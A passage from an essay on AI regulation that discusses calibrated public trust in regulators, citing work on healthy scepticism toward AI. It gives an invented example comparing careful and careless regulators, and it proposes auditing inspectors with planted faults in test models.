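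Local partners also take a risk when they vouch for a regulator. A barber can show a customer the reading on a blood pressure monitor, but a librarian can't check whether an AI model is as safe as the regulator says. If the regulator turns out to be wrong, her neighbours may trust her less, and she may refuse to help again. Some trusted local figures will also dislike the regulator from the start, and when they tell people to ignore it, they will be at least as persuasive as those who support it.

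### Trust that follows performance

The political scientist Pippa Norris disputes the assumption behind all these approaches that more trust is better (*In Praise of Skepticism*, 2022). She argues that people can err by trusting an institution that doesn't deserve it or by distrusting one that does. Sceptics who look at an institution's record before making up their minds are more likely to avoid both mistakes. On this view, a fall in trust is bad only if the institution is still doing its job well.

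Some scholars make the same argument about AI. In *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, Busuioc and Maggetti criticise research that looks for ways to increase people's trust in AI without asking whether the systems deserve it. They warn that this could lead to "manufactured trust", and argue that some "healthy skepticism" helps keep AI fair and accountable. In a 2026 article, *Worthy of Trust?*, they favour calibrated trust, which depends on accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness, according to a summary by Flanders and Nungsari. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that people are right to distrust a system when they have good reason to think someone is using it against their interests.

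These scholars write about AI systems, many of them used in public services, but the argument also applies to regulators. In an invented example, two regulators each test 100 AI models, 10 of them dangerous, and neither ever rejects a safe model.

| Invented figures | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 3 |
| Models approved | 91 | 97 |
| Dangerous models among those approved | 1 | 7 |
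| Chance that an approved model is dangerous | 1.1% | 7.2% |

With no regulator, the chance would be 10%. Someone with calibrated trust would rely on the careful regulator's approval and give very little weight to the careless one's. A campaign that persuaded the public to trust the careless regulator would do harm, because people would stop taking precautions they still needed.

Most people can't tell whether their regulator is careful or careless. They can't repeat its tests, and its record may not help much. Suppose each kind of regulator has approved 20 models and every dangerous one causes a public disaster. The careful regulator would have an 80% chance of a clean record, and the careless one a 22% chance. A clean record is therefore only weak evidence of competence, and waiting for a disaster to provide better evidence means accepting the harm it causes.

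People who can't judge a technical agency for themselves have to trust someone else's judgment, which may come from journalists, academics, courts or a campaign group that has looked into the agency's work. Calibrated trust therefore still requires faith in strangers, but some of that faith moves to the people who check the regulator. Publishing more test results will achieve little with anyone who distrusts those people too.

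A regulator could still make its competence easier to judge by having outsiders plant known faults in test models and publishing how many its inspectors found. In the example, the careful regulator would find about nine in ten and the careless one about three in ten, a comparison a voter could understand without knowing how AI works. Airports check their security screeners similarly, by sending testers through with hidden weapons. People would still have to believe that the planted faults were as hard to find as real ones.
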